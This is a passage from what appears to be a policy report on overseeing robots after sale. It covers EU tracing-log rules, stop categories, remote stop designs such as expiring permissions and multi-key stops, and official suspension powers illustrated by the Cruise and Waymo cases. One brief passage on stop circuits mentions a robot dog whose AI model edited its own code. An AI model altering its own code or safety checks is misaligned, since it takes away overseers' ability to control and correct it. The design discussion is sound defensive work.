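Two of the draft's storage rules are also hard to reconcile. One requires the log to hold at least the last intervention of each type, and the next requires it to keep every intervention for five years. If a manufacturer followed only the first, an owner could hide the half-metre setting by changing it back to two metres, overwriting the earlier entry. Where digital records are not reasonably practicable, the draft accepts physical evidence such as a broken seal. KAN (2025), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, writes that the standard should suit everything from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools. This may explain why the minimum is so low. A humanoid's manufacturer should record more, including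 at least the old value, the new value and the account that made the change.

The standard would help manufacturers meet section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, which deal with malicious attacks and the tracing log. It does not cover point (d), which bans hazardous changes by operators or by the robot itself and is the rule that most concerns manufacturers of learning robots. According to IBF Solutions, the endorsed chapter on corruption in the European Commission's guidance also covers only section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f). The Commission has released this chapter and the three other endorsed chapters as a temporary, partial publication. The complete guide was due in the last quarter of 2026 but had no publication date by 11 November.

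The standard is late. The April minutes give October 2026 as the target for publication, but IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was still in its final vote on 5 October. No result appears to be public. If the vote succeeds, following the standard will create a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The final text may differ from the draft that went out for comment.

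The delay matters most to makers of products listed in Part B of the Regulation's Annex I, which include devices that detect people. Without a standard on corruption, these makers may be unable to certify their products themselves and may need a notified body instead. Industry groups asked for a postponement of sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but in April the European Commission did not foresee one.

### AI requirements due in 2028

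The Machinery Regulation sets few rules for how manufacturers should train, test and monitor AI systems. The EU's AI Act was meant to fill this gap with direct duties for high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed those duties by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, mainly those on classification and on amending other laws.

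The Commission's replacements, due by 2 August 2028, will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions they must reflect, including automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reports would be particularly useful to an overseer, because the manufacturer would have to look for problems without waiting for a request. The list leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, among other duties. The warehouse owner may therefore never have those duties, even after the replacements apply.

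Manufacturers wanted the change because they expected to have to assess the same machine under two laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, says that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. The association calculated this figure from another organisation's study. The AI Act already allowed companies to combine some of the work. In a sheet written before the amendment, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery explained that a machinery inspector could check the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body for AI. Many companies would therefore not have needed a second inspector, but they would still have had to follow two sets of requirements.

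The European Trade Union Confederation makes the opposing case in Social Europe. It describes a forklift whose emergency brake doesn't engage because its AI fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. It argues that the amendment leaves such machines without specific AI safeguards until 2028, and that the Commission might weaken the safeguards when it transfers them. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until the new ones exist, but the confederation points out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

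The wait is mainly due to another part of the same law, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. Those duties would not have applied to the forklift before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require some of the missing records, at least if the forklift's system counts as self-evolving. The confederation's second worry is better founded. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, also says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission missed its deadline, specific duties would apply to high-risk AI in other products but not to AI in machines.

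The trade unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" would exclude systems like the forklift's brake. The amended definition still includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks and any component whose failure endangers people. The warehouse humanoid's person detector clearly qualifies. The AI model that plans its routes may not, because under the recitals, systems intended solely for automation or efficiency do not perform a safety function. It could still qualify if its failure would endanger people.

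### Rules in China and the United States

China has so far relied mainly on guidelines and standards for humanoid robots. In July 2024, a group of Shanghai industry organisations published governance guidelines under which manufacturers should set up risk warnings and emergency responses. The industry ministry formed a standards committee for humanoid and similar robots in late 2025. Such guidelines have no legal force of their own, and many Chinese standards are voluntary.

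In the United States, workplace robots come under general safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Many employers must also record injuries, but they do not have to record changes to a robot's software. Companies that sell consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. That duty could cover a home humanoid with a faulty person detector, but only after the company had found the fault. Neither law requires a tracing log like the EU's.

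### Supervising updates to cars and medical devices

Robot regulators could borrow from two other fields that have rules for changes made after approval. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, covers software updates. An authority first examines how the manufacturer manages its updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any system that the car's approval covers. If the update could affect compliance, the manufacturer must consult the approval authority before releasing it. The car can report an identification number or version for its approved software, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the software that each number or version covers.

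If humanoids had the same rule as cars, an authority could review a manufacturer's plan to cut the slowing distance from two metres to 1.5 before any robot received the update. The Machinery Regulation requires outside review of a planned update only if a notified body certified the system being changed. The rule for cars is less suitable for a detector that retrains itself every night, because the manufacturer would have to assess a new version every day.

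US medical device law deals with repeated changes more easily. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. For AI software, the FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it generally needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

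A plan for the warehouse humanoid might let the manufacturer retrain the person detector every month, provided that each version detected standing and crouching dummies in 299 trials without a miss. It could also let the manufacturer set the distance at which the robot slows down to between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and forbid any change to the safety controller. The regulator would examine the tests once instead of reviewing every version.

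| Change | Machinery Regulation | If the rules for cars applied | If the rules for medical devices applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer cuts the distance to 1.5 metres | The robot logs it; the manufacturer usually judges its safety alone | The authority reviews it first if it could affect compliance | Allowed if the approved plan includes it |
| Owner sets half a metre | The robot must prevent it | The manufacturer must protect the robot against invalid updates | Outside the manufacturer's plan |
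| Detector retrains itself | Forbidden if the result could be hazardous | The manufacturer assesses each version | Allowed if the plan covers it and the version passes the tests |

Change plans would probably suit learning robots best, but they depend on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and on the regulator to notice what the tests leave out. An authority could check the manufacturer's honesty if the tracing log included the test results. Gaps in the tests are harder to catch. A plan limited to retraining would not cover the note about orange vests, so the regulator would also have to ask what the robot may write in its memory and whether those notes can affect its speed near people.

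## Stopping a robot safely

An overseer who discovers that someone has changed a robot's rules may need to stop the robot, but a badly designed stop can injure people. If the warehouse humanoid loses power mid-stride while carrying a box, it may fall on the worker beside it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers sort stops into three categories. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives their definitions from NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what the categories mean for a robot arm.

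| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power | The arm stays on its path until it stands still |
| 2 | Brakes, then holds its position under power | The arm can resume work quickly, but its motors could still move it |

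Universal Robots uses category 0 when an arm exceeds a safety limit or its safety controls develop a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop relies on electronics that may have failed. Control Design recommends category 1 for emergency stops. Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as a worker reaching into the robot's area. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, category 2 causes less wear on the hardware, but a safety function has to monitor the stationary robot and stop it immediately if it moves.

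### An arm, a humanoid and a car

A stopped robot's safe state is one in which it endangers nobody. For an arm bolted to the floor, this usually means brakes on and power off. But OSHA describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker against a post, and locked brakes could keep someone trapped in that position. The EU's Machinery Regulation therefore requires the manual to explain how to free people quickly and gently.

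A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting its power could cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. Suppose the warehouse humanoid and its box together weigh 75 kilograms. At 1.5 metres per second, they have about 84 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 75 × 1.5²). If the robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 590 joules (75 × 9.81 × 0.8), seven times as much. MIT Technology Review reports that a study group at the engineering association IEEE also identified stability as the main safety problem for humanoids.

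The humanoid therefore reaches a safe state by putting the box on the floor and settling into a low, stable posture before powering off. This takes several seconds and some judgement. On a staircase, the robot may have to walk to the landing first.

Stopping a self-driving car at once can be dangerous because of the traffic behind it. At 30 metres per second, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. The car's safe state is usually a standstill at the side of the road, so its steering, brakes and lights need power until it gets there. If the car is on a railway crossing, it has to clear the crossing before it stops.

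Standards for humanoids are still in development. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. The draft excludes road vehicles and robots in homes. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be ready before mid-2028.

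Some manufacturers have kept their robots apart from people in the meantime. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* reports that Agility Robotics' humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Agility's product chief, Melonee Wise, told a trade show audience that the industry lacked even a basic red stop button.

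### The Machinery Regulation's stop requirements

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, even if its power supply or network fails. The warehouse humanoid would violate this rule if its AI model could postpone a stop until the robot had finished loading a truck.

The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, including while the robot is learning a new task or a technician is steering it remotely. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must allow a restart without triggering one. A worker who has just freed a colleague's sleeve from the robot's hand can release the button without setting the hand in motion.

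The rule for ordinary stops is looser. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. OSHA describes a case in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor, the sensor's signal returned, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

The Regulation also requires an emergency stop to be as quick as possible "without creating additional risks", which for a humanoid supports a controlled descent over an immediate power cut. Nothing the machine holds may fall, so its grippers should stay closed when they lose power. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. It might argue that stopping a humanoid only makes it fall, but that argument is weak if the robot could kneel instead.

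### Keeping the stop circuit away from the software

If a stop command passes through the robot's general software, anyone who can change that software can disable the stop. That includes the robot itself, as shown by the robot dog whose AI model edited its own code. The Regulation's section on stopping doesn't specify where the stop circuit must be, but the Regulation does require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

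The safest arrangement lets the robot's software request a stop but never cancel one. The stop button acts directly on a relay or the safety controller, and neither accepts instructions from the AI model or the motion software. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid, because kneeling requires balance, which the motion software normally controls. The software could not override a relay that only cuts the power, but the robot would fall. One solution is to give the safety controller a timer. When someone presses the button, the controller tells the motion software to kneel and cuts the power three seconds later, whatever the software has done. Unaltered software uses that time to lower the robot. If an intruder has altered the software, the robot could walk another 4.5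 metres and then fall, which is dangerous but better than a robot that nobody can stop. A fixed descent program on the safety controller, with its own balance sensor, would be better still.

Some ways of stopping a robot need no electronics. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes ThreeHalves, a four-legged robot under development at the Californian company Satyress. The company says that the robot has fail-safe brakes and stops moving if someone pierces its shared air tanks. Piercing the tanks would require no network or password, but getting close enough could be dangerous because the robot can carry chainsaws.

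### Four ways to stop a robot from a distance

A button helps only someone standing near the robot. An overseer elsewhere has four main options.

| Design | What the overseer does | If the network fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Sends a signed order to stop | The robot keeps working | An intruder can block the order |
| Expiring permission | Keeps renewing a short permission to work | The robot stops when the permission expires | A network fault can stop healthy robots |
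| Reduced mode | Orders lower speed and force | The robot stays in its current mode | A slow robot can still hurt someone |
| Return to approved software | Orders the robot to reload an earlier version | The robot keeps its current software | The earlier version may have the same flaw |

Reduced mode is the best first response to weak evidence. A robot that fails one test may have only a 9% chance of being altered, as in the example of ten altered robots among 10,000, and slowing it down is much less disruptive than stopping it. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing the humanoid from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy by a factor of 25, to about 3.4 joules. OSHA advises using a safety function to monitor any speed limit that protects people, so the safety controller, not the AI model, has to enforce this limit.

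A force limit can also make contact with a person less harmful. But neither limit makes a fall less violent, and neither helps much if the robot is holding a knife.

### A permission that expires

Factories already use a hand-held version of the expiring permission. A technician who programs a robot at close range holds a switch called an enabling device in its middle position. OSHA explains that the robot stops if the technician releases the switch or squeezes it harder, since a startled person might do either.

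For the warehouse humanoid, a remote version could have four steps:

1. Every 10 seconds, the safety controller sends the overseer's server a fresh random number and a signed report of the robot's software.
2. The server checks the report and whether anyone has ordered the robot to stop.
3. If all is well, the server signs the number and returns it as a permission to work for 60 seconds.
4. The controller checks the signature and restarts its countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot puts down its box, kneels and cuts its motor power.

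The 60 seconds start when the controller sends the number, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise, an intruder could hold back a permission and deliver it an hour later. The countdown also has to use the controller's own timer, because altered software could turn back the robot's clock.

If a robot's permission to run expires sooner, an altered robot stops sooner, but accidental stops become more likely. Suppose 300 robots work around the clock and each renewal has an independent 1% chance of failing.

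| Permission lasts | Missed renewals in a row that stop a robot | Accidental stops in the fleet | Furthest a robot can walk after its last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | About 26,000 a day | 30 metres |
| 30 seconds | 2 | About 260 a day | 45 metres |
| 40 seconds | 3 | About 3 a day | 60 metres |
| 60 seconds | 5 | About 1 in 11 years | 90 metres |

Sixty seconds is clearly the best of these, but the robot can travel 90 metres in that time, which is too far in an emergency, so it still needs a local button and a stop signal. The permission is a backup for when an intruder blocks the signal. The robot could also slow to 0.3 metres per second after 30 seconds without a renewal, which would shorten the distance to 54 metres. Each robot would then slow down by accident slightly less than once a day, usually for about 10 seconds.

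Network failures usually affect several robots at once. If a router fails for two minutes, every robot that depends on it will kneel, perhaps in front of a fire exit. Under the Regulation, a lost connection must not create a hazard, so the robots should use the last 30 seconds before they kneel to move out of escape routes. A server inside the warehouse could keep renewing permissions when the internet connection fails. This would give the owner control of the renewals, but the server could be required to get a new permission from an outside inspector every day.

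When the network returns, the robots need a safe way to restart. A worker who took 30 seconds to check and restart each robot by hand would need two and a half hours for 300 robots. After a network failure, a robot could restart by itself if independent sensors showed that nobody was near. But if the server had deliberately withheld permission, a person should inspect the robot first. The server should therefore send a signed refusal when it withholds permission, so that the controller can distinguish a refusal from a broken router.

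Expiring permissions are less suitable for homes. If a manufacturer went bankrupt and shut down its server, every robot that depended on the server would stop for good. A home robot could instead have a permission that lasts a day and switch to reduced mode when the permission expires, so the owner could still use it.

### Returning to the last approved software

Rollback, which returns a robot to approved software, can repair the robot as well as stop it from breaking its rules. It works best for undoing a bad update. For example, if a new person detector misses crouching workers, the manufacturer can restore the previous one while the robot kneels with its motors off.

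Rollback is less reliable after an intrusion, because the earlier version may contain the flaw that let the intruder in. The overseer therefore needs a list of versions that are approved and still safe to run. If no version qualifies, the robot has to stay off.

Restoring the programs alone would also leave the owner's half-metre setting and the note about orange vests in place. A full rollback has to restore the settings, prompt and memory too, but not necessarily the calibration. If a technician has fitted a new camera since the last approval, the old correction factor could make the robot misjudge distances. Before restoring anything, the robot should save a sealed copy of its current state, because the rollback could destroy the evidence of who changed it.

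### The remote stop as a target

The main objection to remote stops is that an intruder could use one to halt a whole fleet. The risk is realistic, as shown by the flaw that let someone on the Vision 60's internal network trigger its emergency stop. In July 2026, US officials warned that foreign adversaries could interfere remotely with networked robots, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*. In a warehouse, a false stop mostly costs money, and an intruder might demand a ransom to end it. A false stop could do far more harm in a hospital that relies on robots to lift patients, or in traffic, where thousands of stopped cars could block ambulances.

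One reply is to require several keys. Suppose three organisations each hold a key, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and each organisation has a 90% chance of responding quickly in an emergency.

| Keys needed to stop the fleet | Chance that thieves can stop it in a given year | Chance that the overseers can stop it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| One, held by a single organisation | 1% | 90% |
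| Any one of three | 3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three keys is better in both respects than relying on a single key. The advantage shrinks if all three organisations store their keys with the same cloud provider, since one break-in could then expose them all. Keys don't help if the program that checks them has a flaw, or if an intruder jams the network until the permissions expire. Collecting two signatures takes time, so one key should be enough to stop a single robot.

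A local override would let people on site undo a false stop, for example when a robot has stopped while holding a patient. But the warehouse owner who cut the slowing distance could use the same override to ignore a justified stop. The override should let someone move the robot to a safe place, but not return it to work. As with the enabling device, the robot could move slowly while a person holds a switch, and the log could record each use. Nobody should be able to override the local emergency stop remotely.

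Overseers can also stop a fleet in stages. If 30 of the 300 humanoids stopped immediately and 30 more stopped each minute, an operator who recognised a false stop order after 90 seconds could cancel it when only 60 robots had stopped. However, if a malicious update had made all 300 dangerous, the last group would keep working for nine minutes. It would be better to slow every robot at once, which is easy to reverse, and then stop them in groups. The overseer should be able to skip the stages if robots are already hurting people, but only with two keys.

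These measures make misuse less likely and less harmful, but they cannot rule it out. The risk of misuse is a much stronger objection to a remote power cut, which could make 300 humanoids fall at the same moment, than to a system that can only make them slow down or kneel. An intruder who controls the manufacturer's update service can already do worse, because new software can make a robot move as well as stop. The stop system should therefore have its own keys and accept no software, so that someone who breaks into it cannot reprogram the robots. Rollback installs software, so it belongs with the update service, which has stricter checks.

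For robots that work near people, a remote stop with these limits is probably worth the risk. Without one, an overseer who discovered a dangerous update at night would have to send someone to every warehouse to press the buttons.

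## Official powers to suspend robots

A remote stop protects people only if someone is willing to order it. The warehouse owner can stop its own humanoids, and the manufacturer may be able to stop every one it has sold, but both can lose money if they do. A public authority could instead issue a suspension order, which temporarily bars a robot, a model or a whole fleet from operating. California has issued such orders to driverless taxi companies. EU product law does not clearly let an authority issue one for a humanoid in a warehouse, although it comes close.

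### The argument for a temporary power

The argument has three premises:

1. A robot with changed rules can injure someone before anyone understands the change.
2. The robot's operator may have made the change.
3. Recalling robots takes too long to prevent the injuries.

If all three are true, someone other than the operator should be able to stop a robot quickly, on incomplete evidence, while investigators find out what happened.

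If the warehouse humanoid's person detector begins to miss crouching workers, engineers may need two weeks to find out why. In that time the robot passes people 2,800 times, so an authority that waits for a full explanation will act too late. But if it suspends robots at the first sign of trouble, it will stop many that have not been altered, since a robot that fails one test may have only a 9% chance of being altered.

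Officials should start by putting the robot in reduced mode. Suppose an altered humanoid causes €1,000 of expected harm a day, for example through a 2% daily chance of an injury that costs €50,000. Stopping the robot costs its owner €200 a day, while running it in reduced mode costs €40 a day and prevents 80% of the harm. The table adds the cost of each measure to the remaining harm.

| Chance that the robot is altered | Do nothing | Reduced mode | Full stop |
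|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **€10** | €42 | €200 |
| 9% (failed one test) | €90 | **€58** | €200 |
| 50% | €500 | **€140** | €200 |
| 91% (failed two independent tests) | €910 | €222 | **€200** |

With these figures, reduced mode is the best choice between 5% and 80%, and a full stop is best above 80%. If the expected harm were ten times as high, a full stop would be justified from 8%, so a single failed test would be enough. The law should therefore require less evidence to stop a robot that could kill someone than to stop one that could only bruise them.

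Operators usually know their robots best and can stop them fastest. But an owner who profits from changing a rule, such as by cutting the slowing distance to half a metre, is unlikely to report it. Officials with the power to suspend robots could also misuse it. A minister might halt a foreign company's delivery robots to protect a domestic rival, or stop a newspaper's printing robots before an election, and call it a safety measure.

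Legislators can limit abuse of the power to suspend robots by restricting suspension to risks of injury, requiring written reasons, publishing every order, and letting an independent tribunal cancel orders. They can also require the authority to send its order to the manufacturer, whose staff then send the stop signal, so that no official can secretly stop a robot. These limits work only where courts are independent. In other countries, the ability to have robots stopped would add to the government's power.

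A recall is slow because it aims to bring the product back or have it repaired. The objection to a faster power to suspend robots is that stopping useful machines also does harm. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a claim by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. If that is right, human drivers making the same trips would have about 5.6 times as many of these crashes.

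However, the figure is weaker evidence after a change. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from the company's earlier miles. A good record with earlier software is some reason to trust the company, but it does not show that a new update is safe. An authority can also preserve most of the benefit by suspending only the dangerous activity.

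### Inspection, withdrawal and recall in the European Union

In the EU, the decision belongs to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets these authorities demand technical documents and, where necessary, access to a product's embedded software. They can also inspect products without notice, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. A sample bought this way could show what a manufacturer's latest update does, but not how a warehouse owner has changed a robot bought two years ago.

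Entering the warehouse may be harder. An authority can enter premises that an "economic operator" uses for its business, but the warehouse owner normally isn't an economic operator. The power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections does not specify whose site, so an authority could argue that it covers the warehouse. Member states may also require an authority to get a court's approval before using any of these powers.

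From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will set the procedure for a dangerous robot:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that the robot presents a risk evaluates it against all the relevant requirements.
2. If the robot does not comply, the authority requires the manufacturer or another economic operator to correct the problem within a reasonable period.
3. If the operator does not do so, or the risk persists, the authority ensures that the robot is withdrawn or recalled, or that its sale is restricted or banned.
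4. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission decides.

The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The authority must give exact grounds and explain how the company can appeal under national law. If the risk is serious and nothing else would remove it, the authority must ensure that the robot is withdrawn or recalled, or that its sale is banned.

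None of the measures in the third step suspends a robot. A withdrawal keeps robots in the supply chain from reaching customers, a recall aims to get robots back from their users, and a sales ban does not affect robots already at work. The nearest equivalent is the authority's power to require corrective action, which can include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". A manufacturer could comply by sending a remote stop that it could later reverse, but the mention of destruction suggests that the action should be permanent. The requirement also applies only to economic operators.

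Tampering also makes it harder for authorities to act. The 2019 regulation requires them to act against a product that is dangerous or does not conform when it is properly installed and maintained, and used as intended or in a foreseeable way. A manufacturer could argue that a robot with a bypassed lock does not meet these conditions. The authority could reply that the bypass was foreseeable and the lock too weak, but it would have to win that argument while the robot was still working.

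The Machinery Regulation allows action against a robot that complies with the rules but still presents a risk. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt a decision that applies immediately. The corresponding article on robots that break the rules has no urgent procedure, which is odd, since those robots are at least as likely to need one.

Labour inspectors can fill part of the gap. The International Labour Organization's 1947 convention on labour inspection, which most countries have ratified, requires that inspectors be able to issue or obtain orders with immediate effect when workers are in imminent danger. National laws differ, but a labour inspector could often stop the warehouse humanoid without proving that its manufacturer did anything wrong. The order would protect the workers at that site, but it would not cover the same robot in a private home or the same faulty software in another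 country.

### Vehicle recalls and workplace orders in the United States

Manufacturers start most US vehicle recalls. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, generally notify owners within 60 days, and repair the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency may have to prove the defect in federal court.

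A recall does not require owners to stop driving, and federal law does not require private owners to have the repair done. Many never do. Some recalls are now much faster because the manufacturer can send a software repair to every car over the internet. This helps when the manufacturer made a mistake, but not when the owner blocks updates to keep a modification.

The warehouse humanoid is not a motor vehicle, so NHTSA has no power over it. OSHA cannot on its own authority order an employer to shut down a dangerous machine. If the employer ignores a warning about imminent danger, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one without first hearing the employer, but that order can last no more than five days.

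### Suspending a permit in California

California has stronger powers over driverless cars because their manufacturers need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate them. In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). New rules added milder measures on 28 April 2026.

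The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for cars that carry the public. The DMV can now restrict how many cars a company runs and when, where and in what weather they drive, or require a human in the car. It can impose such a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The restriction ends when the company submits data that convince the DMV the problem has been dealt with.

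The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit, but it can act immediately on several grounds, including an imminent hazard, false information about safety, an open federal recall of the driving system, and functions that the company did not disclose in its application. The ground of undisclosed functions is the closest the law comes to suspending a robot because its rules have changed, but it is narrow. Companies need advance approval for certain changes, such as driving in a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not for retraining a pedestrian detector.

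After an immediate suspension, a company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of its employees, so the agency reviews its own decision before any court does.

Emergency officials have a quicker power that requires no finding of fault. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they can close an area, for example around a fire, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A similar rule could clear delivery robots from a street or humanoids from a damaged building.

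### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, days after it received permission to expand, its cars blocked emergency workers, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles did not want to stop the service completely, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, another driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes what followed. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

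A driverless car is normally safe once it pulls over, but here the software misjudged the collision, and pulling over may have injured her further. Nobody had tampered with the car, but the case resembles one in which a robot's rules have been changed, because the DMV had to decide whether to stop a fleet before engineers had fully explained its behaviour.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The video officials saw ended at the first stop, and according to the DMV, Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the DMV the complete video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection probably interfered, and that the employees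 did not point out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It said it acted because the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A companion order suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. Tests with a safety driver could continue (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*).

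The DMV ordered Cruise to stop operating rather than sending a stop signal to the cars. Police could impound any car that kept driving under the suspended permit. Cruise obeyed and paused its driverless service in San Francisco, then across the United States. If Cruise had refused, or if an intruder had controlled the cars, police would have had to catch the cars one at a time.

In early November, about two weeks after the suspension, Cruise began a federal recall of all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a crash. This supports the premise that recalls are slow, although the suspension was not especially fast either. An authority with direct access to a sealed recording could have learned about the dragging on the first day.

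The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024. For a company with one main product, a temporary suspension can become permanent. That risk is a good reason to review suspensions regularly, but a weak argument against suspending Cruise, which had given the DMV reason to doubt what it said about its own cars.

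### Waymo's stoppages in 2025 and 2026

California's new rules had their first prominent test in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Another Waymo appeared to try to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because it saw an imminent hazard to construction workers and others. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

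The order was much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo kept its permit and continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it says it provides over half a million rides a week. It also paused driverless freeway trips in other states, which the DMV had no power to require. The DMV acted on a pattern of dangerous behaviour, though Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

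*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the public learned of the restriction only on 17 November. A six-day delay does little harm if the cars have already left the freeway. But if an authority could keep a suspension secret for longer, outsiders could not check whether it had a good reason.

Streets can be blocked when many robots stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. No authority had ordered the cars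 to stop, but an order to halt immediately could block streets in the same way. A suspension order should therefore specify where the robots must stop and by when.

### The British law and a comparison

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to have an authorisation before it may legally drive itself, and a company has to take responsibility for its driving. The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, for instance if the vehicle no longer drives safely and legally. The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold information it must provide, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to tell how quickly a minister would act.

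| | EU machinery law | US vehicle recall | California permit | British authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National authority, sometimes with a court | Manufacturer or NHTSA | DMV | Transport secretary |
| Evidence | A risk, then an evaluation | A safety defect or a breach of a standard | Imminent hazard, false information or another listed ground | Vehicle fails the legal test, or the company breaks its duties |
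| Speed | At least 10 working days' notice, unless urgent | Report in 5 working days; owners told within 60 days | Immediate, or after 30 days | No experience yet |
| Duration | Until the problem is corrected | Until repair | Until the DMV is satisfied | Until the minister lifts it |
| Appeal | Under national law | Federal court | Hearing within 21 days of a request, then court | At least judicial review |

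California's power to suspend works because a company cannot legally operate without a permit. A warehouse humanoid needs no permit after its sale, so an authority has nothing comparable to suspend. It would be reasonable to require permits for large fleets of mobile robots that work near the public, but excessive to require one for every robot arm.

### The European Parliament's proposals of 2017

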